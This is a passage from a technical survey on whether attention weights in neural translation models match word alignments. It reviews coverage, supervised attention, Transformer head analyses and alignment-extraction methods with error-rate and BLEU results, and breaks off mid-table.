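An experiment on speech models gives an idea of how much this mixing distorts the reading of attention. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of each stretch of audio by blanking out random parts of the input 20,000 times and recording how the model's predictions changed. They did the same with the encoder states. In their largest model, translating spoken English into Italian text, cross-attention correlated with influence at 0.55 for the audio and 0.68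 for the encoder states.

The difference between the two correlations reflects what happens inside the encoder. Cross-attention operates directly on the encoder states, so the gap between 0.68 and 1 must have other causes. Across models and tasks, the correlation with the encoder states ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. These figures are for audio and may not carry over to text translation, but they suggest that context in encoder states is only part of the reason why weights and influence diverge.

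For text, Ding and colleagues avoided the problem by tracing influence back to the source words. Their method measures how sensitive a target word's probability is to small changes in each source word's embedding, averaged over 30 slightly altered copies of the input. Because the calculation passes back through the encoder, a source word gets credit for information that ended up at another position. On German–English, the links from a recurrent model had an alignment error rate of 31.4% with this method and 42.8% with attention weights.

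The same trained model depended on the linked source words more than its heatmap suggested. But the 11.4 points do not measure the effect of mixing alone, because the method also uses the identity of the target word, which the attention weights cannot do, and relies on averaging. Without the averaging, its AER was 47.5%, worse than for attention.

### Taking the context out

*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* tested Transformers without an encoder, in which attention is over plain word vectors. They aligned slightly better than the full models on German–English but worse on Chinese–English. This suggests that context in the encoder states is not the main obstacle to alignment, since models without it would otherwise be expected to align much better.

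The models without an encoder translated worse because they lacked context, not because they had learned poor word vectors. On Finnish–English, the model without an encoder scored 15.9 BLEU and the full model scored 18.9. Initializing the first model with the full model's embeddings raised its score only to 16.2, while adding one encoder layer raised it to 17.6. Cross-attention has to make up for the missing context, which may shift its weights away from the aligned word.

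Zenkel and colleagues avoided this complication. They added a separate attention layer on top of a trained Transformer's decoder and left the Transformer itself, including its encoder, unchanged. The new layer had to predict the next target word using only a weighted mix of source vectors, and they varied which vectors it received. The table shows AER in per cent.

| Source vectors in the added layer | German to English | English to German | Merged |
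|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 36.9 | 41.1 | 31.4 |
| Encoder states | 39.2 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| Average of the two | 31.5 | 34.7 | 27.1 |

Plain embeddings aligned slightly better than encoder states in one direction and clearly worse in the other. The average of the two was best throughout. Context can therefore help alignment as well as blur it. If "das" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same embedding, and only context or position can show which one belongs with the next target word. Zenkel and colleagues suggest that source vectors need both context and a strong relation to the original word to align well. Ordinary translation training rewards vectors that help predict the next word, whether or not they keep that relation.

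## Training attention to follow word alignments

Many researchers saw the gap between attention and word alignment as a defect, and from late 2015 several groups tried to close it during training. Some built general knowledge about translation into the attention mechanism, for instance that a source word rarely needs translating twice. Others penalised attention weights for departing from the links an aligner had found. Both approaches brought attention closer to word alignments, and translation usually improved too, though not always because alignment had improved.

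### Constraints that need no alignment labels

Ordinary attention keeps no explicit record of which source words the model has already translated. Tu and colleagues blamed this for two common errors, both of which occurred in one of their Chinese examples. The model translated the word for "close" twice and left out "bèipò" (be forced to). They therefore added a running total of the attention each source word has received, called coverage. After i target words, the coverage of source word j is

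$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{\Phi_j}\sum_{k=1}^{i}\alpha_{kj}.$$

Here Φⱼ is the number of target words that source word j should produce, which the model estimates from the encoder state. The attention score at the next step takes coverage as an additional input, so the model can learn to attend less to source words it has already translated.

In Chinese–English translation, coverage lowered the alignment error rate (AER) from 54.7% to 52.1% and raised average BLEU from 28.3 to 29.9. A version that used ten numbers per source word and updated them with a recurrent network reached an AER of 50.5% and a BLEU score of 30.1. In a sample of 200 sentences, two human judges found that this version left 16.7% of source words untranslated, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary model.

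Alignment and translation did not always improve together. One simpler variant gained 0.8 BLEU with almost no change in AER (54.5%). Tu and colleagues also tried penalising any difference between the total attention on a source word and the number of target words it was expected to produce. This slightly improved alignment but consistently made translation worse. They argued that the penalty was misconceived because encoder states also carry context.

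Cohn, Hoang and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model*, borrowed several assumptions from statistical aligners. One is that words near the start of the source usually correspond to words near the start of the target. To let the model learn this, they added the two positions and the source length n to the attention score, with a trained matrix P:

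$$e_{ij}=v^{\top}\tanh\!\big(W s_{i-1}+U h_j+P\,[\log(1+i),\,\log(1+j),\,\log(1+n)]^{\top}\big).$$

Other inputs are the previous step's attention weights around position j, which help attention move on to the next word, and the total attention position j has received so far. Cohn and colleagues did not measure AER, but their heatmaps have more weight along the diagonal. They tested translation by re-ranking 100 candidate translations from a statistical system. Re-ranking with their model instead of an ordinary attention model raised BLEU from 32.8 to 33.3 on Estonian–English and barely changed it on Romanian–English (46.8 to 46.9).

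Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, trained models for the two translation directions together and rewarded them for attending to the same word pairs. If →α and ←α are the two models' attention weights, the penalty for disagreement is

$$\Delta=-\log\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\overrightarrow{\alpha}_{ij}\,\overleftarrow{\alpha}_{ji}.$$

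The product rewards confidence as well as agreement. Two weights of 0.9 contribute 0.81 to the sum, while two weights of 0.2 contribute only 0.04. A penalty on the squared difference treats both cases as perfect agreement, and it gave a lower BLEU score on the validation set (31.65, compared with 32.65 for the product).

Agreement training lowered the alignment error rate (AER) from 54.6% to 47.5% for Chinese–English and from 52.5% to 46.7% for English–Chinese. This was the largest improvement in alignment among the three methods, but Cheng and colleagues note that conventional aligners reach an AER of about 30% on the same data. Two models trained this way can also agree on a wrong link. BLEU rose by 0.5 to 2.0 points on the five test sets into English and by 0.1 to 1.1 on those into Chinese.

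### Turning links into a training target

In supervised attention, the researcher first runs an aligner such as GIZA++ on the training text. Training then penalises attention weights that depart from the aligner's word links. The finished model translates new sentences without an aligner.

Alignment links must be converted into weights that add up to 1 for each target word, as attention weights do. When a target word has several links, each link usually gets an equal share.

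Words without links need a separate rule. In "So I read the book", "so" has no German counterpart. Liu and colleagues give such a word the links of the nearest linked word, preferring the one on the right, so "so" would share the link from "I" to "ich". *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016) instead directs the word's attention to the marker at the end of the source sentence, which then works much like NULL in a statistical aligner. Garg and colleagues later left unlinked words out of the penalty, the only one of the three methods that leaves the model's attention for these words unconstrained.

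Mi and colleagues also tried a softer target that gives some weight to the neighbours of a linked word, following a bell-shaped curve. With their settings, if "the" is linked to "das", the target gives a weight of about 0.79 to "das" and 0.11 each to "habe" and "Buch".

Let gᵢⱼ be the resulting target weights. The training loss is the ordinary translation loss plus a penalty Δ for the difference between attention and target:

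$$L=-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x)+\lambda\,\Delta(\alpha,g).$$

The constant λ sets how much alignment counts relative to translation. Liu and colleagues compared three penalties, the squared error, the product and the cross-entropy:

$$\Delta_{\text{sq}}=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(\alpha_{ij}-g_{ij})^2,\qquad
\Delta_{\text{prod}}=-\log\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}g_{ij},\qquad
\Delta_{\text{ce}}=-\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}.$$

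The product penalty is the one from agreement training, except that the second matrix is now fixed. Ghader and Monz later used cross-entropy to measure attention loss.

The penalties respond differently to serious errors. In the running example, the model puts 0.40 on "das" and 0.50 on "Buch" when it produces "the". Suppose instead that it put 0.01 on "das" and 0.89 on "Buch". The table shows each penalty for these weights and its derivative with respect to the score of "das", which determines how strongly training raises that score.

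| Weight on "das" | Squared error | Upward push on "das" | Cross-entropy | Upward push on "das" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.916 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.888 | 0.018 | 4.605 | 0.990 |

With squared error, the correction almost disappears when the model is confidently wrong, because softmax responds very little to small changes in a score far below the others. Cross-entropy gives its largest correction in this case. The product penalty takes the logarithm of a total for the whole sentence, so well-aligned words can make up for a badly aligned one. Reducing the weight on "das" from 0.40 to 0.01 raises this penalty by only 0.18.

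The choice of loss function changed the score by at most 0.6 BLEU in two comparisons. On the development set, Liu and colleagues measured 39.4 BLEU with squared error, 39.6 with the product and 40.0 with cross-entropy, against 38.7 without supervision. In *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) measured 20.8 BLEU with squared error and 20.2 with cross-entropy when the translation and alignment losses had equal weight.

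### Three experiments from 2016

These three groups worked at about the same time with similar recurrent models. The table gives their best results. The BLEU scores for the news experiments are averages over three test sets.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Agreement with human links | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Chinese–English news | 1.8 million | AER 50.6% → 43.3% | 33.0 → 35.1 |
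| Liu and colleagues, Chinese–English travel phrases | 30,000 | – | 35.9 → 40.7 |
| Mi and colleagues, Chinese–English news and web text | 5 million | F1 45.8 → 51.9 | 31.1 → 32.7 |
| Chen, Matusov and colleagues, English–French product titles | 516,000 | – | 18.6 → 20.9 |
| Chen, Matusov and colleagues, German–English talks | 165,000 | – | 23.4 → 23.8 |

Liu and colleagues gained 1.6 to 2.5 BLEU on the individual news test sets. GIZA++, which supplied the links for training, had an AER of 30.6% on the test sentences, so supervision closed a little over a third of the gap between attention and GIZA++. The remaining gap is unsurprising, because the model still had to compute attention before the target word was known. Liu and colleagues also note that they set λ to 0.3 to suit translation as well as alignment. A larger value would probably have brought the attention weights closer to the links.

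With only 30,000 sentence pairs, the gain was 4.8 BLEU. The supervised model still scored well below a phrase-based statistical system, which reached 45.1.

Mi and colleagues started from a stronger baseline that already tracked coverage. They measured alignment by F1, where higher is better. Supervision raised attention's F1 by about six points, but attention remained far less accurate than the links it had learned from. The links for their best model came from their best aligner, which was trained on 67,000 hand-aligned sentences and scored 76.0.

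They also tried training the network in two parts, divided just before the final prediction stage, so that the "alignment" part contained the encoder as well as the attention mechanism. They trained this part on the links alone, froze it, and then trained the rest to translate. F1 was 47.4, slightly above the baseline, but BLEU fell by six to seven points on every test set. Training the whole network together afterwards brought BLEU back to about the baseline.

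The frozen encoder had learned only to support alignment, so its states probably lacked information that the prediction stage needed. The result therefore does not mean that following the links harmed translation. It does show that a model can have slightly better alignments than another and still translate much worse. Translation quality depends on what the encoder states contain as well as on which of them receive attention.

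Chen, Matusov and colleagues tested their method on talks and on product titles, which contain many brand names, model numbers and rare words. Supervision raised BLEU on titles from 18.6 to between 20.2 and 20.9, depending on the penalty and its weight. On talks, BLEU rose by only 0.4, and translation edit rate (the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length) worsened slightly, from 60.1% to 60.8%. They show examples of improved alignments on titles but give no alignment scores.

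### Why translation improved

There is only weak evidence that better training links lead to better translations. On the development set, Liu and colleagues scored 40.0 BLEU with links from GIZA++ and 39.6 with links from fast_align. Mi and colleagues found no significant difference in translation between GIZA++ links from one direction, merged GIZA++ links, and links from the much better supervised aligner. These results are a reason to doubt that attention training improves translation mainly by helping the model select more useful source words. Liu and colleagues favoured that explanation because alignment and translation improved together in their experiment.

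The comparison is inconclusive because better links did not produce much better attention. Before smoothing, the model trained on the supervised aligner's links had an F1 of 49.3, compared with 51.0 for the model trained on one-directional GIZA++ links. The coverage results are more direct evidence against the explanation, since Tu and colleagues saw translation improve with almost no change in alignment, and also saw translation get worse as alignment improved.

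Supervision might instead help as regularisation, a constraint that stops a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training text. Liu and colleagues suggested this too. This explanation would account for the large gain on 30,000 sentence pairs, and perhaps for why their supervised model performed steadily late in training, when the ordinary model became unstable. In 2019, Garg and colleagues described the gains from supervised attention as significant on small training sets but modest on sets of millions of sentence pairs.

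The amount of data cannot be the only factor, however. Chen, Matusov and colleagues had three times as many sentence pairs for product titles as for talks, yet the titles gained far more. They thought the alignments in talks were easier to learn without help. Liu and colleagues' supervised model was also better from the first updates, before overfitting would normally be a problem.

That early advantage fits a third suggestion from Liu and colleagues, that the links make training easier. In ordinary training, the error signal starts at the predicted word and can become very weak as it travels back through the network to the attention mechanism and the encoder. The alignment penalty applies directly to the attention weights, much closer to the encoder. It also provides the model with the source words to use at a stage when it would otherwise have to learn them by trial and error.

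An experiment on product titles gives this account some support. Chen, Matusov and colleagues reduced the weight of the alignment penalty by a tenth after each pass through the data and eventually removed it. The model still scored 20.5 BLEU, nearly two points above the baseline. Much of the benefit may therefore come early in training, although they chose the best saved version of the model, which may date from before they removed the penalty.

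The gain may also come from copying, especially for titles. Before training, Chen, Matusov and colleagues replaced numbers and product specifications with placeholders. After translation, a program used the attention weights to put the original text back, and it copied unknown words in the same way. Better attention could therefore raise BLEU by putting a model number in the right place, even if the network produced the same words.

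Chen, Matusov and colleagues explain that attention errors can also spread, because after an unknown word or a placeholder the decoder has little information about what it has just written and is more likely to attend to the wrong place at the next step. Supervising attention might help the decoder recover. Chen and colleagues did not report scores without copying, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from better translation by the network. Mi and colleagues also used attention to replace unknown words. Liu and colleagues mention no such step, so copying is unlikely to explain the gains Liu's group reported.

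None of the three groups ran an experiment that would separate these explanations. They could have rewarded attention for concentrating on any single source word. If this had helped as much as real alignment links, the benefit would have come from having a constraint and not from the alignments. They could also have supervised attention only at the start of training, or measured translation quality with copying switched off.

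Ghader and Monz raised a different objection to supervised attention, that forcing attention to follow alignments would discard any useful context it gathers from beyond the aligned word. The objection is most relevant to verbs, for which about half of the attention in their model fell on source words not aligned to the verb.

The 2016 experiments show that the benefits of supervision outweighed any such loss, at least for those models, but they do not rule out a loss. The penalty allowed the weights to differ considerably from human links, and an AER of 43.3% implies that attention still often differed from them. The encoder could also compensate by including more context in the state of the linked word.

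Mi and colleagues found a hint that a strict target hurts performance. When they spread some of the target weight to neighbouring words, BLEU rose by a further 0.2 to 1.1 points on the three test sets, and F1 rose from 49.3 to 51.9. This may be because neighbouring words supply useful context, or because a softer target is easier to learn. None of these studies tested the objection directly by comparing how well models translate verbs as λ increases.

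### A separate output for alignment

Transformers made supervised attention less important for translation quality, but people still needed alignments for other purposes. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020), in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, describe the transfer of formatting as the most important one. If part of a source sentence is underlined, a program needs to know which part of the translation to underline. Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney (2018), in *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, added alignment information to a Transformer's attention so that a program could impose a user's preferred terms. In their example, the model wrote "strong". The program used the maximum attention weight to identify the source word, then substituted the user's choice, "powerful".

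Such uses need accurate alignment links, but not all of the model's attention has to follow them. Garg and colleagues therefore supervised only one head, in the Transformer's second-to-last decoder layer. They gave the cross-entropy penalty a small weight, λ = 0.05.

They obtained one set of training links by running GIZA++. For the other, they averaged the heads of that same layer in an ordinary Transformer, extracted links in both translation directions and merged them. On their larger German–English data set, 94.2% of the merged links were correct, but they included only 29.6% of the sure links. The new model could learn from these few reliable examples and fill in many of the missing links.

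Garg and colleagues also let the supervised head use the whole target sentence. During training, the decoder processes each sentence twice, once using only the preceding target words to learn translation and once using all the target words to learn alignment. The table shows results for models trained on 5.2 million German–English sentence pairs, with AER in per cent.

| Training | AER into English | BLEU into English | AER from English | BLEU from English |
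|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.5 | 28.7 |
| One head trained on the model's own links | 31.1 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 28.5 |
| Same, with the whole target sentence | 21.2 | 33.2 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Same, with GIZA++ links instead | 17.5 | 33.1 | 19.8 | 28.8 |
| GIZA++ | 19.0 | – | 21.3 | – |

Supervision cut the error rate by more than half, and translation quality hardly changed. The second row is the most informative about how alignment relates to translation quality, because there the same pass produces both the alignment and the translation. The result is strong evidence that this Transformer could translate well without a head that aligned words well. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if all heads had to follow the links, because the model could rely on the other fifteen heads in that layer instead of the supervised one.

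The alignments in the third and fourth rows come from a pass in which the decoder already has the complete translation. They may be excellent, but they do not show where the model attended as it chose each word.

Alignment quality and translation quality also diverged during training. In the ordinary English–German model, AER reached its lowest value, 42.7%, in only the fifth pass through the data and rose to 66.5% by the end. Garg and colleagues suggested taking training links from an earlier version of the model, but choosing that version would require hand-aligned validation data.

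The model trained on GIZA++ links made fewer errors than GIZA++. Garg and colleagues noticed that it was better at linking pronouns to the nouns they stood for. In one sentence, it linked "them" to "Voraussetzungen" (conditions), as the annotators had, but GIZA++ did not. The researchers suspected that making such links requires knowledge of context, which is missing from a model that counts how often words occur together.

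Zenkel and colleagues reused the extra attention layer from their 2019 work, which leaves the trained Transformer and its translations unchanged. They then took three further steps that made the layer's weights match word alignments much more accurately.

The first step was to reward links that lie next to each other. For each target word, the program takes squares of four neighbouring cells in the attention matrix, each covering two source and two target words. It halves the sum of the weights in each square and uses the negative logarithm of the largest result as the loss. If "the" attends only to "das" and "book" only to "Buch", half the sum is 1 and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 if both English words attend only to "Buch", so this reward cannot identify the right links without the prediction task. In early attempts, training converged on linking every target word to the same source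 word, until Zenkel and colleagues randomly disrupted some of the attention scores.

The program then adjusts the attention weights for each sentence pair separately. Because it already has the translation, it can search for weights that make the target words more probable, while keeping the network fixed. It does this for both translation directions at once, so a single set of scores has to make the words of both sentences probable. Zenkel and colleagues used the resulting links to train a final version of the layer, which uses the whole target sentence as input and needs no search.

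On German–English, the extra layer alone had an alignment error rate (AER) of 34.2%. Rewarding neighbouring links reduced this to 27.8%, and searching for better attention weights reduced it to 21.5% in one direction and 17.9% with both directions combined. The final layer reached 16.0% from a single direction, compared with 18.9% for GIZA++. This was the first neural system to beat GIZA++ consistently without learning from its output.

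Shift-AET, which Chen and colleagues presented with Shift-Att in 2020, is simpler. It also leaves the Transformer unchanged and adds a small attention module, here beside the third decoder layer, where Shift-Att works best. The module learns from merged Shift-Att links and aligns the word that the decoder has just read. It adds 1.4% more parameters, raising the total from 36.8 to 37.3 million.

The three systems used the same test sentences for three language pairs. The table shows AER in per cent after merging both directions, with each study's own GIZA++ result in brackets.

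| System | Training links | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Model's own | 20.2 (18.9) | 7.7 (5.5) | 26.0 (27.0) |
| Garg and colleagues | GIZA++ | 16.0 (18.9) | 4.6 (5.5) | 23.1 (27.0) |
| Zenkel and colleagues, 2020 | Model's own | 16.3 (18.7) | 5.0 (5.5) | 23.4 (26.5) |
| Shift-AET | Model's own | 15.4 (17.8) | 4.7 (6.1) | 21.2 (26.0) |

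The two systems from 2020 beat GIZA++ on all three pairs using only links derived from translation models. On Chinese–English, Shift-AET also had a lower merged error rate than GIZA++ (17.2% against 18.5%). It does not always beat GIZA++ in a single direction, however. From French into English, for example, its AER was 9.9%, compared with 7.1% for GIZA++.

Unlike the other two systems, Shift-AET does not need the complete target sentence, so it can align words while the model is still translating. When Chen and colleagues used it instead of Shift-Att to insert dictionary translations, BLEU rose from 34.3 to 34.8 into English and from 26.8 to 28.0 into German. Accurate links helped here by marking where a program should make a substitution, much as they had helped earlier systems copy rare words.

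TransAlign (2025) and OmniAlign (2026) align words using only the similarity of encoder representations, without cross-attention. Both sentences are available from the start, so the alignment does not depend on the order in which a decoder produces words. A word can also have several links or none, because its similarity scores do not have to add up to 1.

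## Alignment in Transformers and large language models

A recurrent translation model usually has one attention matrix for each sentence pair, while a Transformer has dozens. A Transformer's matrices often link the same target word to different source words, so measured alignment quality depends on which matrix a researcher uses. Large language models add a further difficulty because they have no attention mechanism reserved for the source sentence. Researchers have nevertheless found layers or heads in both Transformer translation models and large language models that align words fairly well.

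### Choosing among 48 matrices

A standard Transformer has 48 cross-attention matrices, and a researcher can read a single head, average the heads of one layer, or average all of them. Averaging can link a word to a source word that doesn't get the most weight in any single head. Suppose that, when the model produces "the" in the running example, one head puts 0.6 of its weight on "das" and 0.4 on "Buch", while another puts 0.6 on "gelesen" and 0.4 on "Buch". In the average, "das" and "gelesen" have 0.3 each and "Buch" has 0.4, so the highest-weight rule links "the" to "Buch".

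Li and colleagues (2019) trained Transformers with one to six layers and scored each layer separately, after summing the attention weights of its heads. Their baseline was pointwise mutual information, which uses only word counts from the training text to compare how often two words occur in the same sentence pairs with how often they would by chance. On German–English, this baseline had an alignment error rate (AER) of 53.0%. The table gives the AER of attention in per cent.

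| Layers in the model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6 | | | | | |
| 2 | 45.4 | 67.2 | | | | |
| 3 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 91.0 | | | |
| 4 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 49.5 | 91.7 | | |
| 5 | 86.0 | 67.1 | 50.1 | 67.1 | 93.2 | |
| 6 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |

On Chinese–English, three layers of the six-layer model aligned words better than the word counts did, and the best had an error rate of 45.2%, against 65.7% for the counts. On the other language pair, none of the six layers did better than the counts. In every model with more than one layer, the last layer was the worst for both language pairs. Li and colleagues concluded that attention "may almost fail to capture word alignment" in some models with several layers.

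They suggested that the lower layers are still building a representation of each word, and that the top layers relate phrases or larger units of meaning. There is now a simpler explanation for the lower layers. As the work on Shift-Att showed, they align the word that the decoder has just read, so they score badly when a researcher assigns their weights to the next word. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the same division in their own German–English models. When they assigned each row of weights to the word just read, the second layer had the best AER of all, 29.8%.

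Even under the usual reading, results for the best layer vary between studies that used the same 508 German–English sentence pairs:

| Study | Best layer | AER of the best layer | AER over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 54.0% | 74.6% (mean of the layers' scores) |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | 4 or 5 | 47.7% | 68.4% (mean of the layers' scores) |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | 33.3% | 40.9% (score of the averaged weights) |

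The last column mixes two quantities. The first two studies scored each layer and averaged the scores, which gives the expected score of a randomly chosen layer. Chen and colleagues averaged the weights first and scored the result, so scattered errors in different layers could partly cancel out. The best-layer figures are more comparable, yet they still differ by more than 20 points. Chen and colleagues trained on the same parliamentary debates as Kobayashi and colleagues, so the gap between 47.7% and 33.3% presumably comes from details of training or of converting word pieces into words. An error rate for "Transformer attention" therefore means little without the layer, the reading method and the averaging method.

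Heads within a model also perform different functions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, trained one Transformer to translate in both directions between English and each of German, French and Romanian. It had 144 heads, including the self-attention heads of the encoder and decoder. They then continued training for each of the six directions with a penalty that switched off dispensable heads. This removed about two thirds of the heads, while average BLEU fell only from 28.8 to 28.5. Of the remaining heads, 45 were common to all six directions.

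Some cross-attention heads aligned the current target word with the source, and others aligned the next one. Zhang and colleagues found that heads in the deep layers complemented each other by attending to source words for different possible translation orders. After "I", for example, one head might attend to "habe", which is relevant if the next word is "have", while another attends to "gelesen", which is relevant if it is "read". Both would be useful to the decoder, but at most one would match the gold alignment, and averaging the heads might produce neither alignment.

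### Removing source words

Because attention gave such poor results, Li and colleagues looked for alignments elsewhere in the model. Their main method, prediction difference, measures how much less probable a target word becomes when the model loses a source word:

$$R(y_i,x_j)=P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)-P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x_{\setminus j}).$$

Here y₍<i₎ stands for the target words before position i, and x₍∖j₎ is the source sentence with word j blanked out. R ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.60 with the complete source, 0.25 without "das" and 0.50 without "Buch". The differences are 0.35 for "das" and 0.10 for "Buch", so "the" is linked to "das".

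To blank out a source word, Li and colleagues first replaced it with random words, drawn according to their frequency, and averaged the results. The Chinese–English AER was 44.9% with one replacement and 41.7% with 50. Replacing the word's vector with zeros gave 41.8% and needed only one calculation per source word. They thought this worked well because the model had been trained with dropout, which randomly sets values in the network to zero.

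Their second method adds a matching function to a trained translation model. The function compares each source word's embedding and encoder state with the target word's embedding and final decoder state. They trained its roughly one million parameters on alignment links from fast_align, leaving the translation model unchanged.

| Method | AER, Chinese–English | AER, German–English |
|---|---|---|
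| fast_align | 36.6% | 26.6% |
| Trained matching function | 38.9% | 39.3% |
| Prediction difference | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 45.2% | 54.0% |
| Pointwise mutual information | 65.7% | 53.0% |

Both methods aligned better than attention but worse than fast_align. The matching function could have learned some of its links from fast_align rather than from the translation model. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the function on the same links for Chinese–English models of different depths. Its AER fell from 54.5% with one layer to 38.4% with four and then hardly changed. BLEU rose from 36.5 to 47.2 over the same range. The deeper models therefore contained more information about which words correspond, even though most of their attention layers aligned words badly.

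Chen and colleagues later compared prediction difference with attention on their own Transformers and found attention more accurate. They took attention from the fifth layer, under the usual reading. For translation into English, prediction difference had an AER of 38.1% on German, 32.4% on French and 40.2% on Romanian, and attention's AER was 5 to 7 points lower on each. The advantage Li and colleagues found for prediction difference thus depended partly on how poorly attention aligned words in their particular models.

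Prediction difference did better than fast_align on translations that the model had produced itself, though it had done worse on reference translations. Li and colleagues had people align 200 Chinese sentences with the English output of their six-layer model. On these, prediction difference had an AER of 20.4%, compared with 25.2% for fast_align and 29.8% for the matching function. The figures are not comparable with those for reference translations, because the target sentences and gold links differ. One reason for the change in order may be that a model usually gives its own words a high probability. In forced decoding, they found that AER generally fell as the probability of the target word rose.

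They then used these alignments to study translation errors. In forced decoding, they counted an error whenever the model's most probable next word was not the reference word. In free decoding, they counted each reference word missing from the translation as an error. The table compares error rates for reference words that prediction difference aligned correctly with those for words it aligned incorrectly.

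| Test | Language pair | Errors, correct alignment | Errors, wrong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced decoding | Chinese–English | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Forced decoding | German–English | 23.6% | 35.6% |
| Free decoding | Chinese–English | 31.7% | 40.7% |
| Free decoding | German–English | 23.8% | 40.1% |

In one sentence, prediction difference aligned "faces" in the reference translation with the name of the Romanian president Basescu instead of the Chinese verb, and the model's own translation left the verb out. Wrong alignments were more strongly associated with translation errors for target words that depended mainly on the source. In forced decoding from Chinese, the error rate for these words was 18.6 percentage points higher when they were wrongly aligned, compared with 11.1 points higher for words that depended mainly on earlier target words.

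Li and colleagues suggest that alignment errors lead to translation errors, but their method makes the two hard to separate. If the model gives the reference word a probability of only 0.01, blanking out a source word can lower it by at most 0.01, and the largest of several tiny differences may be little more than noise. The low probability would then cause both the wrong link and the translation error. Difficult words could also cause both. In addition, some of the counted translation errors are acceptable synonyms that do not match the reference. The results show that a wrong link from this method is a useful warning sign of a translation error, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for attention weights.

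### Attention to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that target words in six-layer German–English Transformers often had their highest attention weight on the source sentence's last punctuation mark or on the end-of-sentence token. In the best layer, these mistakes made up 60.6% of all alignment errors under the usual reading, which assigns each row of weights to the word being predicted, and 38.7% when each row was assigned to the word just read.

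The end-of-sentence mark provides little information about how to translate "gentlemen" or "by", but it gives the decoder a way to limit the source's influence. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it cannot give every source position zero weight, but it can put its weight on a position that contributes nothing. The decoder layer adds the head's weighted mix of value vectors, which come from the encoder states, to the state it already has. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the value vectors for the end-of-sentence mark had a length of almost zero.

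If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on this mark, the other source positions share the remaining 0.1. Little information from the source then reaches the decoder state, and the prediction depends mostly on the target words already generated. If the head puts its weight on ordinary source words instead, their vectors affect the decoder state much more. The weight on the mark thus helps control how much the source influences the prediction.

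To check this account, Ferrando and Costa-jussà estimated separately how much each prediction depended on the source and on the earlier target words. They added slight random noise to the word vectors of one sequence, kept the other unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the target word varied. In a sentence that began "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", the prediction of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the earlier target words, particularly "ladies". "By" depended mainly on "begin", and "for" depended strongly on "thanking". All three words had high attention weights on the final source tokens. The prediction of the first piece of the rare name "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source.

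Which token serves this purpose depends on a model's random starting values. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained five models that differed only in these values, and in one of them the final punctuation mark, rather than the end-of-sentence token, had the near-zero vectors. A reader therefore can't tell from the attention weight alone whether the decoder is using a full stop it attends to.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also measured the share of target words that had more than half of their weight on these final tokens. It was 49.1% for adpositions such as "of" and "in", 33.9% for particles, 24.0% for nouns, 12.4% for verbs, 9.4% for determiners and 4.5% for auxiliaries. They interpret this as a tendency of function words, which are often predictable from the preceding words. Adpositions and particles fit this interpretation, but determiners and auxiliaries are also function words and have among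 the lowest shares. The figure for nouns may partly reflect words split into pieces, since the last pieces of a word are easy to guess from the first.

This finding changes the interpretation of many alignment errors. When "for" follows "thanking", a high weight on the end-of-sentence mark is a wrong alignment, but it correctly indicates that the model took little from the source. The arithmetic supports this, because multiplying a near-zero vector by any attention weight gives a near-zero result. The link with the two kinds of context is based on correlations, and whether changing the weights would change the translation is a separate question.

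### Weighting by vector length

If some value vectors are nearly zero, the attention weight alone is a poor measure of how much a position contributes. Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed a correction a year earlier. In a Transformer head, the vector that source position j adds to the decoder is αᵢⱼ f(hⱼ), where

$$f(h_j)=(h_jW^V+b^V)\,W^O.$$

An attention head uses the learned parameters W^V, b^V and W^O to transform the encoder state hⱼ into a vector, f(hⱼ). Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼ f(hⱼ)‖. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the end-of-sentence mark, whose transformed vector has length 0.05, and 0.3 to "das", whose vector has length 1.2. The products are 0.03 and 0.36, so "das" contributes twelve times as much despite having half the weight.

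To score a whole layer, they added the vectors from all its heads for each source position, then measured the length of the sum. This accounts for heads that cancel each other out, but not for source positions whose vectors point in opposite directions, so the length still does not give each position's exact share of the result.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà later tested two other corrections on the same kind of model. One sets the weights on the final tokens to zero and takes the strongest of the remaining weights. The other gives more influence to heads whose value vectors have a larger effect on the prediction. The table shows AER on German–English. All results except those for the two aligners come from the best layer.

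| Method | Row assigned to the word about to be produced | Row assigned to the word just read |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 29.8% |
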